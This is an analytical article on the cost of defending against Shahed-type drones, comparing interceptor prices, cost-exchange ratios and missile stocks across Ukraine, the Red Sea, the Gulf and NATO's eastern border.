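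Every price in the table is for a single missile, rocket or drone, without the launchers, radars and crews that a defence also needs. The budget lists Patriot radars separately, at $2.8 billion for 12 new radars, their spares and upgrades to existing equipment. The US Army wants $111 million for 800 Coyotes, plus $130 million for mobile counter-drone systems and another $130 million for sensors that can travel with the troops. An APKWS rocket needs an aircraft or a ground vehicle to launch it, and an interceptor drone needs a pilot and a radar. The attacker's prices are also incomplete, leaving out factories, launch crews and route planners.

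### The dispute over the Shahed's price

Estimates of the propeller-driven Shahed's cost range from $20,000 to $80,000. An Israeli missile expert estimated $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023. A British analyst who had examined the parts of a captured drone in October 2022 put it at nearly $80,000, and Forbes Ukraine has used $50,000. All of these figures are based on observations from early in the war.

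By early 2024 Russia was mass-producing the drone with African labourers and Chinese parts. Ukrainians took apart one they had shot down that October and found that its engine lacked even a starter or a flywheel. CSIS therefore considered the lowest estimates realistic, but chose $35,000, the midpoint between $20,000 and $50,000, to avoid understating the drone's cost.

The price may have risen again since then. Russia has added better antennas, cameras and modems to many Shaheds, and Inside Unmanned Systems notes that some recent analyses put the price of the Russian versions above the usual range.

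Estimates of the drone's cost also depend heavily on whether they include what Russia paid for the right to build it. *From Shahed to Geran* (CSIS, 2026) describes a $1.75 billion deal with Iran that authorised production at the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan. Spread over 50,000 drones, a little less than the number Russia launched in 2025, the deal comes to $35,000 each, which would double the middle estimate. That overstates the extra cost, because Iran also supplied components under the contract and the share per drone shrinks as Russia builds more.

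### The cost-exchange ratio

The usual way to compare the two sides is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one drone divided by what that drone cost the attacker. If c is the price of an interceptor, p its chance of destroying the drone and a the drone's price, then:

cost-exchange ratio = (c ÷ p) ÷ a

Dividing by p accounts for misses. A weapon that hits half the time needs two shots per kill on average, so each kill costs as much as two shots. If the ratio is above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker.

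If a $4 million missile has a 90% chance of a kill, each drone it destroys costs on average $4 million ÷ 0.9, or about $4.44 million, which is 127 times the price of a $35,000 Shahed. A $3,000 interceptor drone that succeeds 60% of the time would cost $5,000 per kill, a seventh of the Shahed's price.

The next table extends the comparison. For convenience, it assumes that every missile and rocket has a 90% chance of a kill, a figure not based on measurements. The last column assumes a jet-powered Shahed costs $200,000 (roughly €180,000).

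| Weapon | Cost per kill | Ratio against a $35,000 Shahed | Ratio against a $200,000 jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE at $4 million | $4.44 million | 127 | 22 |
| AMRAAM | $1.76 million | 50 | 9 |
| AIM-9X | $690,000 | 20 | 3.4 |
| Coyote Block 2 | $154,000 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| APKWS | $39,000 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Interceptor drone, 60% chance | $5,000 | 0.14 | Usually too slow |

The APKWS costs roughly as much as a propeller-driven Shahed, so Inside Unmanned Systems reasonably treats it as the first fighter-launched weapon that does not lose money on every shot. The Coyote costs more than four times as much as the drone. Breaking Defense's *Army launches search for counter-drone missile priced under $150K* (2026) reports that the US Army is looking for a successor that flies faster and farther for less than $150,000. That limit is slightly above what the Army pays for a Coyote now, so the Army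 seems to want a better missile more than a cheaper one.

Interceptor drones would still cost less than the Shaheds they destroy even if they missed far more often. In early 2026 Ukraine's crews destroyed about one drone for every four sorties. At that rate, a $3,000 interceptor costs $12,000 per kill, about a third of the price of a Shahed, or less if crews recover some of the interceptors that find no target. Ukraine would spend more on interceptors than Russia spent on the Shaheds they destroyed only if the chance of a kill fell below 9% per sortie.

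Missile crews can fire two missiles at once in case there is no time for a second shot after a miss. If each missile independently has a 90% chance of destroying the target, the pair has a 99% chance, but the cost per kill rises to about $8.1 million and the cost ratio to 231.

The cost of using one weapon can also be a poor guide to the cost of stopping a whole raid. CSIS (2026) reports that a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralises nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks. Jamming uses no ammunition. If Ukraine stopped 90 drones in one night, 45 by jamming, 40 with interceptor drones at $5,000 per kill and five with AIM-9X missiles at $690,000 each, the ammunition would cost $3.65 million. That is about $41,000 per drone, close to the price of a Shahed. The five missiles would account for almost 95% of the total, and replacing two of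 them with something much cheaper would save more than making every interceptor drone free.

### When a shot pays for itself

The ratio leaves out whatever the drone was about to hit. Let D be the damage the drone would cause on average if nobody fired, meaning its chance of hitting something multiplied by the cost of that hit. Firing then pays when:

c < p × D

If a Shahed has a 50% chance of hitting a transformer, and a hit would cost $20 million in repairs and lost power, the expected damage is $10 million. A $4 million missile with a 90% chance of shooting the drone down prevents $9 million of that on average, so it is worth firing even though it costs over a hundred times as much as the drone. If the same drone were heading for farmland and likely to do $100,000 of damage, the missile would be a waste, but a $3,000 interceptor with a 60% chance of shooting it down would prevent $60,000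 of damage on average, 20 times the interceptor's cost.

Decoys reduce the expected damage per drone. If 40% of the drones in a raid are decoys and the crew cannot tell which, a drone heading for the transformer threatens an average of $6 million in damage. Firing the missile prevents $5.4 million of that on average, which is slightly more than the missile costs.

Other defences closer to the target matter more. If guns around the transformer would stop 70% of the armed drones anyway, the missile can make a difference against at most the remaining 30%. Without decoys, its expected benefit falls from $9 million to $2.7 million, and the crew would do better to leave the drone to the guns. A missile can therefore be worth firing to protect an exposed power station but not a well-defended one.

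Commanders can compare some of these costs before a raid by deciding which sites justify an expensive missile, but no crew does so during one. Commanders also have to weigh deaths and injuries, which are hard to compare with a missile's price.

### What each hit costs Russia

A defence that shoots down most of the drones makes the remaining ones expensive for the attacker, who has paid for the whole raid. If the defence stops a share r of the drones, the attacker's cost for each one that gets through is:

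a ÷ (1 − r)

| Share stopped | At $20,000 per Shahed | At $35,000 | At $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40,000 | $70,000 | $160,000 |
| 80% | $100,000 | $175,000 | $400,000 |
| 90% | $200,000 | $350,000 | $800,000 |
| 95% | $400,000 | $700,000 | $1.6 million |

Raising the interception rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of drones that get through, which doubles the attacker's cost per hit from $175,000 to $350,000. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it again. The cost-exchange ratio does not measure this large benefit of good defence.

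CSIS arrived at the same $350,000 per target struck, using a record of actual Russian attacks that Petro Ivaniuk had compiled from the Ukrainian Air Force's social media posts. The record covers more than 19,000 missiles and drones between September 2022 and December 2024, including over 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90% of the Shaheds were shot down or otherwise failed to arrive, so Russia needed about ten drones, at $35,000 each, for every one that reached its target. CSIS did not calculate a cost-exchange ratio because the record does not show whether a missile, a machine gun or spoofing stopped each drone.

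By the same calculation, the cheapest Russian missile per target was probably the Kh-22, a heavy air-launched cruise missile that got through almost 95% of the time, at about $1 million. The Shahed costs less per target at any of the disputed prices, since even an $80,000 drone would cost $800,000 per target. But a Kh-22 carries about 1,000 kilograms of explosive and a Shahed about 50. Per kilogram of explosive delivered, the missile costs roughly $1,000 and the drone $7,000. The Shahed is therefore cheaper for hitting many targets that a small warhead can damage, but not for destroying a large one.

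The study's figure could be wrong in either direction. The record counts decoys and cheaper drones as Shaheds, so Russia may have spent less per hit than calculated. But some drones get past the defences and then miss. About a quarter did so in May 2026, and the same share would raise the cost per hit to around $467,000. The missile prices come mostly from Ukrainian media, so the comparison with the Kh-22 is less reliable than the Shahed figure.

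The researchers also argue that firing a ground-launched version of the AIM-9X, which they price at just over $1 million, at a one-way attack drone loses more than $600,000. They get this figure by subtracting the $350,000 cost of a successful hit from the price of the missile, which is a fair comparison only if the drone has already survived every other defence. If guns or jamming would probably have stopped the drone, the missile destroys just $35,000 worth of Russian equipment.

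### Stocks and production

At the end of 2026, a defender who fires a Patriot missile cannot always buy another, so the missile's price, the only cost counted so far, is not its whole cost.

The United States had about 2,330 PAC-3 MSE missiles before its war with Iran and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in the first 39 days, according to estimates in Small Wars Journal. According to Korte, CSIS analysts estimated that 759 to 827 Patriot missiles were left by late July 2026. Because the stocks are secret, the analysts worked from budget documents and public statements. American officials disputed that there was a shortage, and Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, said the military had "everything it needs".

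American and allied forces fired Patriots chiefly at Iranian ballistic missiles, against which CSIS sees no good alternative to the Patriot, but they also fired some at drones. Senator Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained in March about firing $4 million Patriots at drones, Small Wars Journal reports.

Refilling the stock will take years. Lockheed Martin makes about 650 PAC-3 MSEs a year, and half of them go to the United States, according to Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The US Army received 214 in 2025, fewer than in either of the two years before, according to Army Recognition. The Army has quadrupled the total it wants to own, from 3,376 to 13,773. The Pentagon has asked for 3,203 in 2027, up from 357, but the first of these would not arrive until May 2029. Shephard Media expects manufacturing limits to hamper the increase (*Pentagon’s 800%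 PAC-3 MSE surge faces production bottleneck as Patriot demand soars*).

Park and his co-author write that the main problem is now time rather than money. In July the Army expanded a one-year order into a seven-year contract worth $58 billion. At the 2027 price, that would pay for about 13,300 missiles, or 1,900 a year, close to Lockheed's target of 2,000. Until new production lines open, Ukraine and 17 other countries that use the missile must compete with the United States for the existing output.

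The other missiles are also scarce relative to the size of Russian raids. In November 2026 Russia launched about 214 long-range drones a day. The table shows how long each supply would last at that rate, assuming it takes one missile or four interceptor-drone sorties to shoot down each drone.

| Weapon | Supply | Days of raids |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | About 650 made in a year | 3 |
| Coyote Block 2 | 800 in the US request for 2027 | 4 |
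| AIM-9X | 137 made a month, or about 1,640 a year | 8 |
| AMRAAM | 1,811 in the US request for 2027 | 8 |
| Interceptor drones | 40,000 made in January 2026 | 47 |

A month's output of interceptor drones would therefore last about six times as long as a year's output of AIM-9Xs, though most of those interceptors cannot catch a jet. The AIM-9X production rate comes from CSIS and is probably out of date, but it would have to grow many times over to change this conclusion.

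If a crew cannot replace a missile, it should weigh the damage the missile would prevent now against the damage it could prevent later, rather than against its purchase price. In the transformer example, a Patriot prevents $9 million of damage by destroying the Shahed. Suppose that next week the same missile would have a 70% chance of stopping a ballistic missile that would otherwise do $30 million of damage. Keeping it would then prevent an expected $21 million of damage, so the crew should leave the Shahed to a weaker defence, even though the Patriot's purchase price is less than the $9 million of damage it would prevent now.

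Ukraine faces this choice in an extreme form. It intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8%, between September and late November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The number of interceptions comes from the Air Force, which did not publish the number of launches, so that figure is an estimate by the research group Frontline Data Lab.

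President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot missiles a month, about a quarter of what it got under the Biden administration, while Russia was launching roughly 120 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a month. If all 12 had hit, Ukraine could have stopped about a tenth of the Russian missiles. The Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was holding back about 60 more Patriot missiles, some of which European countries had already paid for.

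The shortage is therefore mainly due to low deliveries, and there is no public count of the Patriot missiles Ukraine has fired at drones. But at 12 missiles a month, firing three at Shaheds would use a quarter of the supply. For Ukraine, this scarcity is a stronger argument for cheap interceptors than the cost ratio of 127, especially since allies pay for many of the missiles.

### The argument over the cost curve

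Paolo Surico, an economist at London Business School, argues in the Financial Times that relying on missiles that cost many times as much as a $30,000 Shahed is financially and strategically unsustainable, according to the school's *The economics behind modern drone defence*. He recommends cheap, mass-produced interceptors alongside the high-end systems. He thinks countries will get the cheaper interceptors sooner by changing how they buy weapons, for example by testing faster and letting new companies compete, than by spending more.

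The arithmetic supports Surico on large-scale defence. Russia launched 6,421 drones in November. Stopping them all with Patriots would have cost about $28.5 billion, if enough had existed. Using AIM-9Xs would have cost $4.4 billion, more than four times what the US Army requested for defence against small drones for all of 2027. Interceptor drones at $5,000 per kill would have cost $32 million, but they could not have caught most of the jet-powered drones. Surico's argument therefore proves that no country can use expensive missiles as its ordinary answer to mass raids, though a particular shot may still have been justified.

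Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said the United States had "flipped the cost curve" and that the days of using expensive defences on cheap targets were over, as Mitchell quotes him in the Modern War Institute article. The Pentagon made a similar claim in November. It said the military had sent Central Command more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, 1,300 one-way attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines during the year, for about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

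That works out at about $31,000 per item, so most of the counter-drone systems must be cheap. Calculating a cost-exchange ratio would also require the number of drones that each weapon shot down and the number of rounds it used, and the announcement gives neither. It credits the improvement partly to cheap American attack drones, which save money on offence but don't lower the cost of stopping a Shahed. The deliveries show that Central Command now has cheaper options, but there is no proof yet that its crews mostly use them.

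Mitchell agrees that firing a Patriot at a $500 drone is unsustainable, and he wants more Coyotes and other cheap weapons. But he worries that the military will apply the same reasoning to everything it buys. He argues that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents, and that a $4 million missile is not expensive next to a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew.

This is the rule c < p × D in words, and it is convincing for a warship. A $4 million missile with a 90% chance of a kill pays for itself if the incoming weapon has even a 0.2% chance of sinking the destroyer. But Mitchell's comparison uses the ship's full value instead of the expected damage, and a small drone that could at worst break a radar threatens only a tiny part of the $2.5 billion. The comparison also treats the supply of missiles as unlimited. When a ship has few left, the defender also has to consider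 the damage the next attack might do.

Mitchell's main examples show that a country needs Patriots, but not that it should use them against Shaheds, because they concern other targets. One is Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024 with 200 ballistic missiles, which no cheap interceptor could have stopped. Another is a Ukrainian Patriot crew's destruction of a Russian A-50, a radar aircraft worth about $350 million. Mitchell wrongly dates this to 2022. Ukraine received its first Patriots in 2023 and reported shooting down the aircraft in January 2024. The error does not affect his point that long-range missiles do things no drone interceptor can.

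He adds that air defence keeps enemy bombers away from the places that have it, a benefit that no calculation can measure. This is plausible, since each side in Ukraine keeps its aircraft well back from the other's missiles. But the benefit is hard to test or put a price on, so planners cannot use it to decide how many missiles to buy.

Romania has had the same argument on a much smaller scale. Its air force shot down six drones in 2026, one over Estonia and five in Romanian airspace or over Romania's economic zone in the Black Sea, using Sidewinder missiles that cost more than €350,000 each. Sandu-Valentin Mateiu, a Romanian reserve officer whom Lazăr interviewed, argues that such shots shouldn't be judged by price alone.

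Six missiles cost about €2.1 million, which a NATO member can easily afford to protect its airspace and shipping. Lazăr also points out that the jet-powered Gerans Romania recently shot down are no longer drones worth a few thousand euros. They cost €180,000 each, about half the price of the missile. The Romanian case shows that this ratio matters little to a country that fires a few missiles a year, but it offers no guidance for a country that faces 200 drones a night.

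### Whether jet engines shift the balance again

Jet-powered Shaheds lack the original's main advantage, its low price. They cost several times as much as the old models, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026). At €180,000 each, they would cost about six times as much. No breakdown of that price has been published, but it is consistent with Russia's reported spending plans. Building 3,000 a month at that price would cost about $7 billion a year, and NV reported that Zelenskyy says Russia intends to spend $12 billion next year on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions combined.

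Russia also seems to pay more for each jet-powered Shahed that gets through. In late November, Ukraine intercepted 77% of jets and 91% of other drones. At $200,000 per jet and $35,000 per other drone, Russia spent about $870,000 for each jet that got through and $390,000 for each of the others. A jet would have to cost less than about $90,000 to bring its figure below that of the other drones. The size of the gap is uncertain because the other drones include decoys, which cost less and raise the interception rate.

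A jet-powered Shahed costs Russia about six times as much as a propeller-driven one, but stopping it may cost Ukraine over 100 times as much. An interceptor drone kills a propeller-driven Shahed for about $5,000. Jet-powered Shaheds can often fly too fast and too high for those interceptors (Altman 2026, *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*), so Ukraine has to use aircraft and missiles. With an AIM-9X, each kill costs around $690,000, before fuel and maintenance.

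In these examples, jet engines have raised the cost-exchange ratio from 0.14 to 3.4, moving the balance back towards the attacker. The size of the shift across a whole raid depends on which weapons shoot the drones down. The foundation of Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian volunteer who raises money for drones, estimates that stopping one jet-powered Geran costs between $2,000 and $4 million (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save $25,000*). The foundation considers cheap interceptor drones the only affordable answer, though it has an interest in saying so.

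A faster interceptor could restore much of the advantage. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a Ukrainian member of parliament, gave NV prices of $15,000 to $20,000 for cheap versions and $45,000 to $100,000 for high-quality ones that can handle such speeds. His wording leaves it unclear whether he meant whole interceptors or only their engines and guidance. If he meant whole interceptors, a $45,000 model would break even against a $200,000 jet with a 23% chance of a kill, and a $100,000 model with a 50% chance. Ukraine's propeller-driven interceptors achieved about 23% per sortie in early 2026, but 50% would be much harder for a new weapon that has to close on a jet within a few seconds.

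APKWS guided rockets would be cheaper still. At $35,000 each and with a 90% chance of a kill, they would cost a fifth as much as the jets they destroyed. But their short range will probably lower that chance, and supplies are already tight.

Some jet-powered drones may remain too fast for any cheap weapon. *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that another Ukrainian lawmaker expects the newest to reach 1,000 km/h and says Ukraine will need missiles as well as interceptor drones against them. A drone that fast is effectively a small cruise missile. If its price rises accordingly, Ukraine could use an AIM-9X against it at a better cost ratio than today's, but would still have to obtain the missile.

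## Drone defence outside Ukraine

Ukraine turned to cheap defences because it had few missiles. The American, British and Gulf forces that faced Iranian-designed drones elsewhere had modern aircraft and well-stocked arsenals, and they mostly relied on these at first. They adopted Ukrainian methods later, as their stocks fell.

### The Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Over the next 15 months, US Navy ships fired 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 missiles of two other types and 160 five-inch shells, according to TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. That was more air defence missiles than in the previous 30 years, according to the title of Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports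 380 separate engagements, but this is probably a count of rounds fired, since the missiles and shells also total 380, so it can't be used to work out a hit rate.

Most of Ukraine's early improvised defences do not work at sea. A ship cannot surround itself with thousands of microphones or send gun trucks to wait along a drone's route, and it may have to stop a ballistic missile minutes after facing a drone. RUSI reports that the Royal Navy sometimes fired £1 million Aster 15 missiles at drones.

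Putting APKWS guided rockets on fighter jets saved the most money. American and allied forces destroyed more than 325 Houthi drones between January 2024 and early 2025, over 200 of them in flight, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The campaign was the first combat use of APKWS against aircraft, though the magazine does not report how many of the drones the rockets shot down. The United States diverted rockets meant for Ukraine to the Red Sea for the campaign.

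The Navy has since fitted Coyote and Roadrunner interceptors to four destroyers, starting with USS Bainbridge, after what *U.S. Navy Installs More Counter-UAS Systems On Destroyers* calls real-world successes in the Middle East. The interceptors give captains a cheaper weapon than the SM-2 to use against Shahed drones. They do not address the launch sites, which American aircraft from a nearby carrier had failed to put out of action. The Houthis partly halted their attacks in January 2025 after a ceasefire in Gaza, but in November 2026 they were firing at Gulf states.

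### Iranian drones over the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated mainly against the Arab states of the Gulf, several of which host American bases. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then a combined 190 to 392 a day for the next seven days. Drones made up 71% of the total, and Iran fired two-thirds of them at the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Missiles made up 68% of the attacks on Qatar.

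The UAE initially published unusually detailed figures. The running totals in the table come from Arab Times' *UAE Intercept 161 Iranian Ballistic Missiles, 645 Drones* (2026), Al-Monitor (2026), Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026) and The Aviationist (2026). The percentages and the number not intercepted by 8 March are calculated from these totals.

| Total up to | Drones detected | Intercepted | Not intercepted | Interception rate |
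|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 689 | 645 | 44 | 93.6% |
| 3 March | 812 | 755 | 57 | 93.0% |
| 8 March | 1,422 | 1,342 | 80 | 94.4% |
| 9 March | 1,440 | 1,359 | 81 | 94.4% |

The UAE's defence improved after the first days. Between 3 and 9 March the UAE stopped 604 of 628 drones (96%), though the raids were also much smaller by then. Drones still got through far more often than ballistic missiles. By 9 March, 81 of 1,440 drones had fallen on Emirati territory, compared with two of 253 ballistic missiles. Another 18 missiles had fallen into the sea.

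These rates are higher than Ukraine's 87% for 2025, but that does not mean the Emirati defence was better. The UAE is about a seventh of Ukraine's size and faced about 144 drones a day, compared with about 219 a day in Ukraine in April 2026. The UAE also displayed the wreckage of a Shahed-238, Iran's jet-powered model, but gave no sign that Iran used many of them. Nobody outside the Emirati military has checked the counts.

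After about ten days the ministry began reporting only how many drones and missiles it had "engaged". Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute thought this was for security, since Iran could infer from each published interception that the UAE had one interceptor fewer. By 31 March the UAE had engaged 1,977 drones, 433 ballistic missiles and 19 cruise missiles, according to Janes. Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026) puts the total after six months at nearly 3,000, so about four-fifths of the attacks came in the first month.

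The Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 drones and ballistic missiles by June, according to their joint council (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). The war continued into November, when Iran attacked Kuwait for the first time since September and said its targets were American drone and missile installations at Ali Al Salem air base (Daily Maverick, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, 2026).

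### What got through, and what stopped the rest

The deadliest strike on American troops was a drone attack at Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March, which killed six and injured scores. RUSI reports that the site lacked counter-drone and early-warning equipment, two years after the drone attack on Tower 22. On 8 March Kuwait stopped two of five drones. Two others blew up fuel tanks near the international airport, and the fifth hit a government building in Kuwait City.

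In Saudi Arabia, two drones struck the American embassy and a strike partly shut down the Ras Tanura refinery, according to Kyiv Post's *Gulf Defenses Unprepared for Iranian Drones, Analysts Say*. By mid-March the targets included oil fields, ports, airports and homes in at least seven countries, according to *Iranian drones and missiles hit regional oil fields, airports, military bases* (2026) in FDD's Long War Journal. Despite a high interception rate, the region's oil and air traffic were not safe. Some of the earliest hits destroyed warning radars, which made it easier for later drones to get through.

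Aircraft carried out much of the visible defence. Army Recognition reports that Emirati F-16s and Mirages helped stop the drones, and a video from 8 March shows eight Shaheds being shot down, apparently by the 30-millimetre cannon of Apache helicopters. Saudi Arabia released similar video of what appeared to be F-15s and Typhoons intercepting drones. British jets also took part, and an F-35B pilot fired two air-to-air missiles at two drones over Jordan. The missiles probably cost at least ten times as much as the drones.

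Helicopters are better suited than fighter jets to shooting down Shahed drones. A jet must slow almost to a stall to stay behind a Shahed, and if it misses, it must go round again. A helicopter flies at about the drone's speed, so its crew can take their time. In The National's *Apache, Merlin, Wildcats* (2026), Tim Ripley, the editor of Defence Eye, called the drones "sitting ducks" for helicopters. However, the UAE has only about 30 Apaches.

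Crowded skies were dangerous for the defenders as well. On 1 March Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake.

The fighting also used up interceptors quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that Gulf states had used at least 2,400 by 30 March, against almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds. JINSA, an American think tank, estimated that the UAE and Kuwait might have used about 75% of their Patriot missiles and Bahrain 87%, according to The Jerusalem Post.

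The figures do not show that cheap drones caused this, since firing two interceptors at each ballistic missile would alone have used 2,400. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Breaking Defense that the Gulf states seemed to be saving ground-based missiles for ballistic targets and leaving drones to aircraft. If so, the drones mostly used up flying hours and air-to-air missiles.

### What the Gulf took from Ukraine

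Ukraine offered help within two weeks. President Zelenskyy said in March that 228 Ukrainian specialists were in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Jordan, where local crews handled ballistic missiles and the Ukrainians handled Shaheds (The Jerusalem Post). In April he said the Ukrainians had used Ukrainian interceptor drones to shoot down Shaheds in several of these countries (Vakulina, 2026, *Ukrainians shot down Iran's drones in the Gulf*). He did not say how many they shot down, and no Gulf government has published a figure.

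Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar each signed a ten-year agreement with Ukraine at the end of March. The deals cover interceptors, software, electronic warfare and naval drones, according to Euronews (2026). Ukraine is to receive money, crude oil and diesel, and in some cases interceptors to protect its power stations. A Saudi company had already agreed to buy Ukrainian-made interceptors, according to Al Defaiya's *Reports* (2026).

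The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* gives reasons besides price for the Gulf's interest: American factories are slow to replace missiles, American policy keeps changing, and Washington restricts how buyers use its weapons.

Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian specialists had gone to an American base in Jordan, although President Trump denied that the United States needed Ukraine's help. The US military also began using Ukraine's Sky Map software that spring.

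The UAE would probably benefit more from interceptor crews and good radars around key sites than from a copy of Sky Fortress, Ukraine's microphone network. Ukraine's microphones and gun trucks work because they stand along hundreds of kilometres of the drones' route over land. The UAE is only about 100 kilometres from Iran at the closest point, mostly across water, and a Shahed covers that distance in roughly half an hour. Most of what the Gulf states need to protect is also in a few places, such as refineries, ports and desalination plants.

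CSIS recommends that the United States also make interceptor drones its first layer of defence, and cites Ukrainian officials who put the interceptors' success rate above 60%. The recommendation holds even at the one-in-four rate of early 2026 because the interceptors are so cheap, but at that rate an army that had planned on 60% would have trained fewer than half the crews it needed.

Production outside Ukraine is growing from a low base. Factories linked to the Florida company Powerus make about 3,000 interceptor drones a month, according to Stephen N R in *Iran war's new defence lesson*. Their Guardian interceptor is based on Ukrainian technology and costs about $5,000. Powerus, which has a partner near Mumbai, hopes to reach 15,000 a month by mid-2027, which would still be well under half of what Ukraine made in January 2026.

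The larger sums still go to established makers. Raytheon's contract for Coyotes, launchers and radars, signed in September 2025, is worth up to $5.04 billion and runs to 2033. In July 2026, Britain gave three small firms a total of £3.16 million to develop cheap interceptors (Singsit, 2026, *UK awards contracts to SMEs for new low-cost drone interceptors*), a sum equal to the price of three Aster 15 missiles.

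RUSI's commentary argues that money was never America's main problem in drone defence. In 2020 the US Army announced a $1.2 billion project for an initial 144 armoured vehicles with short-range air defences, but six years later it was still short of equipment in the Gulf. The commentary recommends that buyers stop experimenting at some point and order one system in quantity, even at the risk of picking the wrong one.

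### NATO's eastern border

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russian drones crossed into Poland in larger numbers than in any earlier incursion into a NATO country. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the military had recorded 19 violations of Polish airspace. Warsaw's main airport closed for several hours. Dutch F-35s and Polish F-16s, supported by an Italian radar aircraft, shot down three or four drones. The rest crashed, many in fields, and most of those investigators recovered were unarmed Gerbera decoys.

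The worst damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki, which lost its roof. The newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had malfunctioned and hit the house, and a minister, Tomasz Siemoniak, later said that this was the likely explanation. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows why a pilot in peacetime may reasonably decide not to shoot down an unarmed drone.

A few days later, two Romanian F-16s followed a Russian drone for part of its roughly 50-minute flight through Romanian airspace but held their fire because of the danger to people below. Romania shot down six drones in 2026. Falling wreckage is much less likely to hurt anyone over the Black Sea, though ships are at risk. Lazăr notes that more seafarers died in the Black Sea this year than in any other maritime region.

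NATO responded to the Polish incursion within two days with Eastern Sentry, an operation that moved more fighters and air defences to the border. The EU's answer is slower and mostly financial:

| Programme | Money | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| European Drone Defence Initiative, a planned network of sensors and weapons first called the "drone wall" | No single budget | First capacity due by the end of 2026, full operation by the end of 2027 |
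| SAFE, EU loans for all kinds of weapons | €150 billion, of which Poland's provisional share was €43.7 billion | Loans until 2030 |
| SAN, Poland's own system of guns, missiles, jammers and interceptor drones | About 15 billion złoty, or €3.5 billion | Contract signed in January 2026, delivery over about two years |

Less of this equipment has reached the border than the funding suggests. Poland and Romania began receiving the American Merops interceptor in November 2025, and Lithuania has a pilot version of Sky Fortress. These are the clearest cases of NATO countries fielding systems first proven in Ukraine.

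Ukraine's methods only partly suit NATO's eastern border, where drones arrive a few at a time and often by accident. Poland is at peace and can't accept falling wreckage and closed airspace every night, as a country at war can. Unless Russia launches a large-scale attack, Poland needs sensors that identify drones early more than it needs thousands of interceptors.

### Drones launched from inside a country

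All these defences are aimed at drones that come from across the border. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine bypassed Russia's by launching small attack drones from inside Russia. The drones were hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried close to air bases. The drivers apparently did not know what they were transporting. The roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out towards parked bombers. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

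Ukraine's security service said it had used 117 drones, hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Satellite images and Ukraine's footage show roughly a dozen wrecks, which better supports the American estimate. But Russia cannot replace the Tu-95 and Tu-22M bombers it lost, because it no longer builds them.

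The attack left the defenders almost no time to react, because a drone flying at 100 km/h from a truck 5 kilometres away arrives in three minutes and never passes the border radars. The bombers stood in the open, and a small charge can set a fuelled aircraft alight. Israel used a similar method less than two weeks later, when agents inside Iran launched drones at air defences and missile launchers.

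Russia afterwards spread its bombers across more bases, some much farther east, and police began searching trucks. Dispersal limits the loss from one attack but makes the aircraft harder to maintain. Shelters would protect better against small charges, but hangars for large bombers are expensive and slow to build.

Western air forces have the same weakness. In December 2023 unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights, and in November 2024 others appeared over British bases that American aircraft use. In March 2025 the US Marine Corps gave Anduril a contract worth up to $642 million to protect its installations from small drones. The Ukrainian attack in June added urgency to work already under way. In August the Pentagon set up a counter-drone task force whose jobs included defending bases in the United States.

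### Airports, prisons and stadiums

Copenhagen airport closed for nearly four hours on 22 September 2025 after reports of drones. Oslo airport closed the same night, Munich on two nights in early October, and Brussels and Liège in November. The first Munich closure stranded about 3,000 passengers. Causing such a closure costs a drone operator almost nothing, and the airport has little choice but to close, because a drone weighing a kilogram or two can damage an airliner's engine or windscreen.

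Danish leaders suspected that Russia was responsible, but the authorities had published no proof by the end of 2025. In many cases it is not certain that there was a drone. The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the website Dronewatch examined about 60 reported incidents across Europe that autumn and found solid evidence of drones in only a few. Others turned out to be aircraft, stars or lights on the ground.

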